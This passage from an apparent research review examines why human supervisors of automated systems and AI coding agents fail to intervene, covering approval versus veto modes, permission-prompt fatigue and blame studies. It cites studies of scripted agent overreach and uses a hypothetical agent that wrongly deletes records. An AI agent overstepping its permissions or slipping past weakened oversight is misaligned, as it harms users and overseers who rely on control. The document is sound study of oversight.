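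The experiment provides evidence that trust matters. Participants followed the model's recommendations more closely than the human ones, although the recommendations differed by no more than two percentile points. The default and the effort of changing a recommendation were the same for both sources, so reluctance to act cannot explain why participants followed the model more closely. They may have done so partly because they usually received recommendations from the source they had chosen.

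### Which explanations remain open?

Failing to notice an error, trusting the machine and having a heavy workload often go together. A programmer who trusts a passing check may miss an error because they don't read the code. A person watching three tasks may trust the log because they have no time to look at each page. The table shows, for each study, whether these explanations or the real downsides of stepping in could account for people leaving a machine or its output alone. "Open" means that the study does not rule out the explanation.

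| Study | Not noticing | Trust in the machine | Workload or lack of time | Real cost of intervening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *To crash or swerve?* | Excluded: participants read about the danger | Does not apply | Unlikely | Open: the car might hit a bystander |
| Christen and colleagues | Unlikely: a message gave a warning | Unlikely | Open: ten seconds to decide | Open: one person dies |
| Salatino and colleagues | Unlikely: almost no errors in the easy trials | Open: cadets received advice | Open: several risks to weigh | Open: allies might die |
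| *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* | Open | Open: the AI influenced decisions | Open | Open: risk of collateral damage |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Likely: 39 of the 43 remaining errors | Open: the automatic check had passed | Open: careful checking took longer | Small: a correction harmed nobody |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Likely in most cases | Open: one participant believed a false log | Open: three tasks at once | Small |
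| Tang and colleagues | Likely in many cases | Open | Open: two panels to follow | None: participants watched a recording |
| Guo and colleagues | Open | Open | Open | Open |
| AbdElazim and colleagues, missing income | Excluded: the question pointed out the gap | Does not apply | Unlikely | Open: a wrong value in the data |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Open for the errors that staff missed | Open | Open | Open: an investigation intrudes on a family |
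| Sele and Chugunova | Likely: no feedback on errors | Open: participants followed the model more closely | Unlikely | Small: a lower payment if the change was wrong |

In the studies where people certainly knew about the problem, stepping in could harm someone or put a wrong value in the data. Where stepping in carried little risk, many of those who left the machine alone did not know that anything was wrong. Neither group of studies covers a supervisor who sees the delete commands, thinks the agent is probably destroying records and still does not press stop. The nearest cases are the four in which programmers recognised an error but did not fix it, and it is unclear whether they held back or could not find the solution.

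## Does it matter whether the machine asks permission or runs until stopped?

It should matter to a supervisor with omission bias, because it determines what happens if she does nothing. The bias should make her refuse too often when the machine asks permission (approval mode) and stop it too rarely when it runs until stopped (veto mode). In practice, people in approval mode grant nearly every request, often without examining it. The more limited evidence on veto mode suggests that people have practical reasons for waiting.

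In veto mode, a supervisor can let a faulty run destroy records by doing nothing, but in approval mode the supervisor has to approve the run first. That is why the biased supervisor in the worked example had two thresholds, 25% for stopping a run and 3.6% for refusing one.

When a machine asks permission, letting it proceed becomes an act, but stopping it becomes an omission only if the user can leave the request unanswered. Many permission prompts have an "allow" and a "deny" button, and the work halts until the user presses one. The user then has to act either way, like the Belgian cadets who pressed a key even to hold fire, and omission bias no longer clearly favours either answer.

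### Sheridan's levels of automation

The engineer Thomas Sheridan ranked ten ways of dividing control between a person and a machine. The table condenses his list, as reproduced in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (Dekker and Woods, 1999).

| Level | What the machine does | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | |
| 2 to 4 | Offers all the options, a few of them or a single suggestion | |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval |
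| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Veto |
| 7 to 9 | Acts, then informs the person always, on request or at its own discretion | |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | |

On the scale, the move from level 5, where a person must approve, to level 6, where she can veto, is one more step towards automation. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that this move changes the kind of causal role she has. A process that needs her approval produces nothing without her, whereas a process she can veto runs without her unless she redirects it. If she watches such a process and chooses not to intervene, she makes no causal difference to that particular result, although Baum and Laux add that her watching still has value because she would have stopped a defective result.

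If the causal explanation of omission bias is right, a supervisor should feel worse about lost records after clicking "approve" than after failing to use a veto. However, Baum and Laux analyse concepts and did not test how supervisors feel.

Supervising a running agent does not quite fit level 6, where a person can veto an action before the machine takes it. The supervisor often sees a command only after the agent has carried it out, which is closer to level 7, and stopping the agent then can leave a job half finished. Baum and Laux's criterion is whether the supervisor can step in before the output takes effect. Their example is a car that brakes in an emergency too quickly for anyone to correct it. The same car might ask for confirmation before changing lanes and choose its own route unless the driver objects, so one person can be in approval mode and veto mode on the same journey.

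### Pilots in approval mode

Aviation researchers call it management by consent when a machine asks permission before acting, and management by exception when it runs until stopped. In a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred management by consent and most often gave control as their reason. Their preferences moved towards management by exception when workload or time pressure was high, or when the task was not critical.

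That shift is reasonable if each request takes attention away from flying, since answering can then do more harm than good, especially when little is at stake. The pilots also had reason to want to be asked, since 78.2% of those surveyed had been surprised by automation at some point, and many said overriding it was too easy, too difficult or both. But a preference for approval mode does not show that pilots catch more errors in it.

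Olson and Sarter (2001) tested how well pilots do when the automation needs their consent. Thirty pilots flew eight descent scenarios while responding to clearances, which are air traffic controllers' instructions authorising a change of height, speed or route. Every scenario contained a conflict, either because the clearance had incompatible goals or because the automated systems carried it out in an unsuitable way.

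The pilots often failed to detect the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so allowed unsuitable machine actions. They did particularly badly when the fault was in how the automation carried out the clearance, and they were most likely to miss a conflict when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attributed this to poor feedback from the systems and the difficulty of predicting what the automation would do next.

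These pilots consented too readily because they had not seen the problem. Omission bias would have made them withhold consent too often, so their missed interventions are not evidence of it. Because all of them were in approval mode, the experiment cannot show whether they would have missed more or fewer conflicts in veto mode.

### Why a required click need not be a considered act

Approval mode protects people only if they examine what they approve. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and its standard setting long required permission for these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of the permission prompts, and the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%.

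Users who approve most commands are not necessarily careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. If only 1% of requests were unsuitable, a user who refused 3% would be refusing too many. The same users were willing to say no when Claude Code presented a plan, rejecting it 39% of the time, although some of those rejections may reflect a preference for another approach rather than a fear of harm.

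Anthropic needed cases with a known right answer to find out whether people were reading the permission prompts. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and approving the prompt did not run the command.

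Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier that reviews each action blocked 89% of the same commands.

Most testers (86%) clicked "allow" on a dangerous command, even though people who are reluctant to cause harm by acting should be especially unwilling to do so. They may not have read the prompt, understood it, or cared, since they were working in a test environment with no project of their own to lose. Testers refused less often as a session went on, which suggests habit, although those who saw 50 prompts may have differed from the rest in other ways.

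Anthropic used the study to justify replacing manual approval with the classifier, so it had an interest in the result. Willison (2026), a software developer who comments on AI tools, accepts that people get tired of confirming actions and that the classifier is better than constant approval. But he points out that the classifier still misses 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claim that the system resists malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages.

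Smaller studies also suggest that people approve many requests without weighing them. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read permission prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

Even someone who reads an approval prompt carefully may learn little from it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in working products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. This resembles the problem Olson and Sarter's pilots had, since the person agrees to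 an action without being able to foresee its effects.

Approval can also become the normal response. After clicking "allow" 50 times, a user who clicks "deny" is doing something unusual, and norm theory predicts that she would regret a needless refusal more than a needless approval. Clicking "allow" would still be a physical act, but she might treat it as the default. None of these studies tested this.

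### Air traffic controllers in veto mode

Dekker and Woods studied a planned system in which pilots would choose their own routes and controllers would step in only when something went wrong. The system did not exist yet, so they gave mock pages from future rulebooks to four working controllers, a flight dispatcher and a pilot, and asked the group to solve an incident together on a static radar picture.

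In the incident, an aircraft lost its radio just after reporting that it had begun to climb, when two streams of traffic were about to cross. Its altitude reporting had probably also failed, and nobody knew whether it would land nearby or continue to its home base. One controller proposed taking charge of all the incoming aircraft and keeping them five miles apart. The others objected that this would cause "a mad scramble" and might use twice the space needed.

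The group then considered weaker measures. They could have required every pilot to announce each manoeuvre, but a busy controller could not have followed all the messages. Taking over only the nearest aircraft would have mixed two kinds of control in the same airspace and could have made matters worse. A general warning would have been little use unless the group knew where the silent aircraft was going. In the end, one controller asked, "Since we don't have all the parameters, do we have to do anything?" Another suggested the incoming pilots could see the aircraft better on their own displays.

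Dekker and Woods describe a double bind that air traffic controllers face in deciding when to intervene. If they intervene early, they have little evidence to justify it and must restrict many aircraft because they don't yet know which ones are in danger. Waiting gives them more information, but by then there may be little they can do. Dekker and Woods argue that an alarm triggered when some measure crosses a threshold has the same problem, since designers tend to set such alarms too early or too late. They recommend that the machine instead show continuously how hard it is working to keep the situation under control.

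Experience may not teach controllers when to intervene, because if they intervene early, they can't find out whether they needed to. They may gradually wait longer until a near miss frightens them into acting early again.

These controllers did nothing, as omission bias would predict, but they had considered several ways of acting and found a practical objection to each. Six people discussed the incident as a group with no time limit, so the study cannot show how often a controller at a live screen would wait. Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report on automated steel plants, where supervisors often let faults escalate because they did not know how their own actions would interfere with the machine's attempts at correction. These supervisors may have been unsure what their actions would do, rather than averse to causing harm.

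Waiting can be the better choice even when the probability of error is above the break-even point, because the simple formula assumes that the supervisor must decide now. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the database agent is in error, and ten more minutes of watching would settle the question. With the figures from the worked example, stopping immediately has an expected cost of $8,000. If a faulty agent would destroy records worth $30,000 in those ten minutes, waiting and then stopping it only if necessary has an expected cost of 20% of that, or $6,000. She should therefore wait, although 20% is well above the 10% threshold. The two choices have the same expected cost if a faulty agent would destroy $40,000 of records while she waits, and above that amount she should stop it at once.

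A supervisor who lets a doubtful run continue for a while is not necessarily biased. To tell, an investigator would have to know how fast the damage was growing and how much the supervisor could expect to learn by waiting.

### How users of coding agents choose between the modes

Claude Code users can switch off permission prompts and work in veto mode, where the agent keeps going unless they stop it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares users with different amounts of experience.

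| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy: newer users approve each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

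Anthropic lists other possible causes. The product required approval by default, so some users may just have been adjusting it to their preferences, and experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start.

Detecting omission bias from the interruption rates requires a record of which turns needed an interruption. At a rate of 9%, users interrupt 90 turns out of 1,000. If those were exactly the turns that needed it, the users supervised the agent perfectly. If 300 turns needed an interruption, they missed at least 210, and if only 20 did, at least 70 of the interruptions were unnecessary. Omission bias could be common in the second case, but the rate is 9% in all three.

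Many interruptions also have nothing to do with preventing harm. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. A low interruption rate could therefore just mean that users explain their tasks well.

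Task complexity also matters. When other companies ran agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. One likely reason, according to Anthropic, is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The pilots in the survey also moved towards veto mode when they were busy or when a task was less critical, but complex tasks are not necessarily low-risk.

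By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports, 80 of which involved users who had approved all the agent's actions in advance. These users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session, regardless of how they felt about acts and omissions.

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated classifier the default for new sessions on several plans. The classifier blocks actions it classifies as risky and lets the rest go ahead. The user approves actions by hand only if the classifier blocks three in a row or twenty in a session. Most users who keep this default will now have to intervene to stop an action rather than to allow it, so the February figures describe a product with the opposite default.

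### An experiment with three permission systems

Randomly assigning people to approval or veto mode would avoid the problem that users choose their own mode. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, randomly assigned people to three permission systems, but none was a veto. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a scripted day of email, travel and shopping. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks participants had set and 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what participants had asked for.

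One group had to allow or deny every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. Members of the last group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Permission system | Participants | Requests for overreach that participants approved |
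|---|---|---|
| Approve or deny every action | 34 | 40% |
| A model screens the actions first | 44 | 46% |
| Participants write their own rules | 35 | 67% |

The people who wrote rules mostly put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they usually agreed when the agent asked. Before the simulated day began, participants had also said how they would want an assistant to handle examples of these actions. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule led the agent to request an action for which the person had answered "never", and the person approved 24 of these requests.

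The 67% figure covers only requests that participants' own rules had sent to them, so it is not directly comparable with the other two. A fairer comparison is the share of all overreach that each system blocked, which was about 60% for people who answered every request, 54% with the screening model and 40% with self-written rules. Yan later added some participants to the rule-writing group without randomising them, but the result was similar in the original random sample.

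Approving overreach was sometimes reasonable. Nearly everyone let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, an unrequested call that did no obvious harm. Far fewer agreed to a public post about the trip (21% of those who answered every request) or a $25 lounge pass (32%). These participants evidently distinguished between requests, unlike most of the testers who saw the dangerous command. They had only 18 requests to answer, and nothing real was at stake.

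People in the experiment had to press a button to either approve or deny a request, so it cannot show whether they approve less when only approval requires an act. For actions that can be undone, Yan suggests, but did not test, a design in which the action goes ahead after a short countdown unless the user cancels it, which is Sheridan's level 6. An experimenter could turn this into a reversed-default test by adding a version that shows the same information for the same length of time but refuses the request if nobody answers.

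## Are supervisors blamed more for intervening wrongly or for failing to intervene?

People who read about a fatal crash tend to blame a human supervisor somewhat more for overriding a machine that was right than for failing to override one that was wrong. The gap was 13 or 14 points on a 100-point scale in two studies. It reversed in a third, and the stories differed in other ways that could explain it. People blame supervisors heavily for either mistake, so fear of blame could push supervisors towards waiting or intervening, depending on their instructions and who reviews the decision.

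### Two drivers and one pedestrian

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and six colleagues asked Americans about imaginary crashes. Each car with shared control had a primary driver, who drove, and a secondary driver, who watched and could override the first. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When a machine drives and a person watches, as with Tesla's Autopilot, the person is a supervisor who can veto the machine's actions.

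In one story, a self-driving car is carrying its only passenger, Hank, along a two-lane mountain road. A man is walking in the left-hand lane, and the car rightly stays in the right-hand one. Hank overrides the car, which swerves and kills the man. The researchers call this a bad intervention. In the other story, the man is walking in the car's lane and the brakes fail. The left-hand lane is empty, but the car does not swerve and Hank does not override it. This is a missed intervention, in which both Hank and the car make a mistake.

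In the first three studies, participants rated on 100-point scales how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death. The researchers combined the two ratings because they did not differ significantly. The last two studies asked only about blame for missed interventions.

| Study | Participants | Stories | Extra blame for the human when both drivers erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | One pedestrian at risk | 16.9 points |
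| 2 | 779 | The same, plus cars with a single driver | 17.5 points |
| 3 | 973 | A choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 points |
| 4 | 375 | Missed interventions presented as news articles | 10.7 points |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | The same as study 4 | 2.6 points |

When only one driver made a mistake, that driver received more of the blame, whether human or machine, but when both did, the human received more. All five differences are statistically significant, though the one in the representative sample is very small. The machine also seems to receive less blame when a human supervises it. In study 2, a machine that failed to swerve scored 75.6 for blame when it drove alone and 59.5 under human supervision.

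These results compare a human with a machine, whereas omission bias concerns the comparison between the same person's wrong act and wrong omission. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, gives the averages for that second comparison.

| Study | The human's role | Swerves wrongly | Fails to swerve | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
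| 1 | Supervises a machine | 86.9 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| 1 | Supervises another human | 84.2 | 74.0 | 10.2 |
| 2 | Supervises a machine | 83.1 | 70.2 | 12.8 |
| 2 | Drives alone | 84.5 | 75.7 | 8.8 |
| 3 | Supervises a machine | 38.0 | 41.6 | −3.6 |
| 3 | Drives alone | 35.9 | 38.1 | −2.3 |

In studies 1 and 2, observers judged the harmful act more severely than the harmful omission, as omission bias would predict. But shared blame may explain part of the difference, because a supervisor who fails to intervene shares the blame with a faulty machine, whereas one who wrongly swerves is alone at fault. When a human drives without automation and has nobody to share the blame with, the gap between act and omission is 8.8 points instead of 12.8.

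A more serious problem is that in studies 1 and 2 the brakes fail only in the missed intervention, which gives observers a reason to blame the car as well. Even for an ordinary car with a human driver, ratings of the car or its manufacturer rose from 17.6 in the wrong intervention to 36.3 in the missed one. In study 3 the brakes fail in both stories, and the human gets slightly more blame for failing to swerve.

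Study 3 does not settle the question because it also changed the stakes. The human either swerves away from one pedestrian into five or stays on course towards five when swerving would have killed one. Awad and Levine point out that refusing to steer into a person who was safe is not obviously an error. That should have made observers more lenient towards the omission, but they were not. A cleaner test would use the same brake failure in both stories and leave one lane empty. The researchers analysed the two kinds of mistake separately, so the differences in the table have no significance test.

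### Drivers with little chance of avoiding the crash

Hank could see an empty lane and had the means to reach it, but real supervisors often get much less help. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 people about a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time. It then encountered an unfamiliar situation and signalled the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to do so and the car crashed.

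Each participant read one of five versions, in which the driver was either paying full attention or had been distracted for a shorter or longer time. Some distracted drivers had chosen to look for a podcast or read the news on the car's screen, while others' minds had wandered to dinner or holiday plans.

On a 100-point scale, participants rated the driver's responsibility about 65 points higher than the vehicle's and 56 points higher than the manufacturer's. They rated distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones. Ratings did not differ significantly between drivers who had chosen the distraction and those whose attention had drifted. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but they did not reduce the blame accordingly or shift it to the manufacturer.

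The driver failed to act in every version, so the experiment cannot show whether a wrong manoeuvre would have attracted more blame. It does show that observers can judge even an unintended omission harshly when the machine has signalled that help was needed.

*Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, a law-review article by Avery, found the same tendency among 30 people eligible for jury service. They read 16 reports of accidents that followed a handover from an AI to a human driver. The reports varied in the driver's recent practice, the difficulty of the situation and the time between the handover and the crash. Participants rated who was at fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average was 12.5, and no report averaged 28 or more. In a separate comparison, where one human handed over to another, participants divided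 the fault equally.

Difficult situations reduce blame in some experiments. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared mistakes in simple, novel and complex driving situations. In the second of its two studies, 317 people each read five crash stories. Blame averaged about 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. Participants blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes, but each driver, human or machine, was alone in control.

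Avery's scale measured only how participants divided blame between the human and the AI, so it could not have detected such a reduction if it applied equally to both. The contrast with Beckers and colleagues is harder to explain, but observers may see a complicated junction as bad luck and still blame a driver whose mind wanders, even though long supervision makes minds wander. If so, they might have more sympathy for a supervisor who misses an error because the log is hard to read than for one whose attention lapses after six hours of watching it.

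### Cancelling an approved strike

Blame also depends on what others have already approved. In *AI in the Sky* (2017), Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz described a planned missile strike on terrorists who were preparing a suicide bombing. Commanders had approved the strike, but it put a child at risk. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI then either launched the missile or cancelled the strike.

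In the first experiment, 26% of participants thought it morally wrong for the pilot to cancel and 15% thought it wrong for him to launch. Omission bias would produce the opposite pattern, because launching is the act that may kill the child, while cancelling leaves the terrorists free to kill others. For the drone and the AI, 20% thought cancelling was wrong and 28% thought launching was wrong. The analysis excluded participants who did not accept that a machine could make a moral decision. They were 29% of those who read about the AI and 51% of those who read about the drone.

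Blame followed a similar pattern. After the researchers adjusted for overall differences between agents and between decisions, the pilot received 7.2 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, and the machines received 7.2 points less. The adjustment makes the two figures equal and opposite, and they measure how differently people treated humans and machines, not how much total blame each received.

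Most participants in the two later experiments wanted the missile launched, so cancelling probably looked like the wrong decision to them. That does not explain why they judged the pilot and the machines differently, since they thought all of them had about the same obligation to launch. Malle and colleagues suggest that people saw the pilot as part of the chain of command, which made it harder for him to justify going against an approved order and easier to justify carrying it out.

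To test this, in one version they gave the pilot full authority to decide. The ordinary pilot received over 20 points more blame for cancelling than for launching, but the authorised pilot received only 8.5 points more. The difference between the two gaps fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

If the same applies to the database agent, blame would depend less on whether the supervisor pressed a button than on whether she departed from an approved plan. If she stopped a run that her manager had approved, she would risk blame for defying the manager as well as for the outage. Explicit authority to stop any run might reduce that risk.

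### When the law requires supervision

The law generally punishes an omission only if the person had a duty to act and was able to. A passer-by usually has no legal duty to stop someone else's malfunctioning machine, but someone whose job is to supervise it may have one. A supervisor with such a duty who fails to act can be guilty of an offence or liable for damages.

Supervisors can face criminal punishment for failing to intervene, as happened after the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving test car, in Arizona in 2018. Uber had put a safety driver in the car to take over in an emergency. Avery describes video from the car that shows her looking down until just before the collision. A county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but a grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years'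 probation. The case is not evidence about omission bias, because she failed to pay attention rather than deciding not to intervene.

Autonomous weapons raise the same question when the harm may be a war crime. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be guilty of crimes committed by forces under his control if he knew or had reason to know about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent them. The article was written for human subordinates who commit crimes, and a weapon is not a subordinate in that sense. To convict an operator for failing to stop a weapon, a prosecutor would probably have to show that the operator had a duty to supervise it, could have aborted the attack in time and had the state of mind the crime requires. An operator with ten seconds to decide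 and unclear information might meet only the first of these conditions.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These organisations must also suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a risk of serious harm.

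These duties fall on companies and public bodies, not directly on the employee supervising the system. But an employer can pass them on through a job description, which a court might consider in deciding whether the employee was negligent. The high-risk rules do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety law.

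### Does fear of blame make supervisors wait?

If observers blame wrong interventions more, a supervisor who wants to protect herself has a reason to wait. The ratings from the car stories allow a rough estimate of how strong that reason is. If Hank cares only about blame, and expects 86.9 points for a wrong override, 72.7 for a missed one and none for a correct decision, he should override the car when the probability of machine error is above 86.9 / (86.9 + 72.7), or about 54%. If he cared only about minimizing deaths, the threshold would be 50%, because either mistake kills one person. Fear of blame would therefore change his decision only when the probability was between 50% and 54%.

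The effect could be much larger for the database supervisor, whose break-even probability was 10% because lost records cost nine times as much as a needless outage. If managers blamed her in proportion to the loss, but gave acts the extra weight found in the car stories, her threshold would rise only to about 12%. If they blamed her as Hank's observers did, without regard to the size of the loss, it would rise to 54%. Ignoring the size of the loss would therefore distort her decisions far more than blaming acts more than omissions would. The car studies cannot show which assumption is more accurate, because the two mistakes they compare always kill the same number of people.

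There is some evidence that having to answer for a decision makes people cautious about change. In *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (1994), Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger had people play a drug regulator deciding about a medicine that would help some patients and harm others. They found that accountability strengthened people's preference for the status quo when change would harm someone. Stopping the database agent also harms the customers who lose the service, so a supervisor who has to justify her decision might become more reluctant to stop it. But participants may have preferred the status quo rather than inaction, and the task did not involve a machine.

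The money game in *The omission strategy* gives more direct support, since players let time run out more often when someone could punish them.

In *Don't blame me* (February 2026), Faas, Uth and colleagues studied supervisors' sense of responsibility rather than how much blame they expect. In their experiment, 274 people watched videos of an autonomous delivery drone and oversaw it through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Ten seconds after an alarm, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI left six, four, two or one of the actions available and greyed out the others as unsafe. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

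Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than the other groups did. Those with two, four and six actions did not differ significantly, so reducing the options lowered felt responsibility only when it left no choice. Participants with one option also made better decisions, because the AI never removed the right answer in the first nine situations.

The reported counts are weak evidence against the idea that fear of responsibility made people passive. If it had, those who felt most responsible should have rejected all the actions most often, but there were 22 rejections among people with one action, who felt less responsible, and between 6 and 11 in each of the other groups. The evidence is weak because rejections made up fewer than 2% of decisions and the paper gives a slightly different total elsewhere. Rejecting everything also could not save the drone,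 and a person with one option had no other way to disagree with the AI.

Awad and Levine suggest that drivers may also learn to leave a machine's mistakes uncorrected so that the machine takes the blame. Judging by their own ratings, this would often fail. When Hank left the robocar's mistake alone in study 1, he scored higher than the machine (72.7 versus 57.2). Drivers might still try it if they misjudged how other people would react, but the researchers did not measure what drivers expect.

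In some situations, the prospect of blame should make a supervisor intervene. Beckers and colleagues found that a driver who ignores a takeover request can expect most of the blame for the crash. A safety driver who knows about the Arizona case has reason to brake even when she is unsure. Likewise, an employee told to stop any run that deletes live records has reason to stop a run even when she is unsure. Fear of blame may lead these supervisors to stop the machine too often, and their employers could mistake the needless interventions for distrust of the machine.

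Approval mode changes the incentive again. If a supervisor approves a run that destroys records, her approval is on record, so fear of blame gives her a reason to refuse. But if a manager has promised the finished database by noon, she may get into trouble for refusing.

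## Does time pressure make people more or less likely to intervene?

Time pressure makes people miss more of a machine's errors, and in veto mode a missed error means that the machine carries on. Whether it also changes omission bias is unclear, because the few experiments on that point disagree. A deadline could affect the supervisor of the database agent in three ways:

- She has less chance to notice the error. With ten seconds to read forty lines of log, she may never reach the delete commands.
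- She has less chance to weigh the harms. She has seen the commands, but has to choose between an outage and lost records on a first impression.
- The default course takes over if she has not decided in time. The agent carries on in veto mode and stays idle in approval mode.

Time pressure could change how an operator weighs the harms, make her overlook the commands, or make her run out of time. Only the first could alter omission bias itself, because in the other two cases she makes no choice. In veto mode, where the system proceeds unless someone stops it, all three can allow a faulty run to go ahead.

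### Noticing the error

In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to screen each X-ray image of luggage, either alone or with advice from a decision aid of high or low reliability. People made worse decisions under the shorter limit, and they agreed with many of the aid's incorrect recommendations. In most cases, the person and the aid together did worse than the aid would have alone. An aid could reduce the harm from time pressure, but only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. A hurried supervisor might therefore do better to read the log before looking at the agent's status panel.

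In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, Tatasciore and Loft (2024) asked people to assign uninhabited vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting automated advice. Participants caught fewer of the automation's errors with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. They had to respond to the advice either way, so a reluctance to act probably doesn't explain the difference.

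People take in less when they hurry. *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* reports that participants in a simulated medical search task searched less under time pressure, although a highly reliable aid made up for the loss. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* mainly found that people relied more on automation when pressed for time. It also describes earlier research in which people compared faces with about 60% accuracy after seeing them for 0.2 seconds and nearly 90% after two seconds.

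The evidence on noticing errors is the most consistent of the three, and it agrees with what Olson and Sarter found for hurried pilots in approval mode. But most of this evidence concerns wrong advice rather than a machine that is already running.

### Weighing the harms

Psychologists make opposite predictions about a person who knows about the danger but has no time to think. In Joshua Greene's dual-process model, a person's first, emotional response is to refuse to cause harm, and it takes effort to work out that causing some harm would prevent more. A hurried supervisor would then be more reluctant to press stop. But if harmful acts seem worse than harmful omissions because people think about who caused the harm, a supervisor without time to think about that would be less reluctant.

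Zheng, Wang and Tian (2025), in *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, compared the predictions by occupying people's memory instead of limiting their time. In the first experiment, the 97 Chinese students whose answers were analysed had to memorise a simple or complicated pattern of dots while deciding whether one person should die to save five. Each dilemma had two versions. In the action version of the trolley story, the student could press a lever to divert the trolley towards one worker. In the omission version, a friend was about to press the lever and the student could stop him, so the worker died if the student did nothing.

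| Pattern to memorise | Sacrificed one person by acting | Sacrificed one person by not acting |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 57% | 75% |
| Complicated | 71% | 70% |

Students who had to remember the simple pattern were 18 percentage points more willing to accept the sacrifice when it required no action. This gap disappeared among students who had to remember the complicated pattern. Zheng and colleagues think that students with attention to spare considered their own responsibility for the death, and that the harder memory task interrupted this. If so, a busy supervisor would show less omission bias than one with time to think.

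A second experiment with 98 students, in which the victims now included a member of the student's own family, did not repeat the result. Students with the simple pattern accepted the sacrifice in 31% of the action dilemmas and 38% of the omission dilemmas, compared with 44% and 55% for those with the complicated pattern, so the gap was no smaller under load. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people expect praise for giving up a relative to save a group, so they do not dwell on blame. But the students still accepted the sacrifice significantly more often when they did not have to act, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

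Critics of the method have pointed out that, in the omission versions, a student who lets the friend press the lever may be deferring to him, assuming he knows something the student does not. The memory task also differs from a deadline because the students could take as long as they liked.

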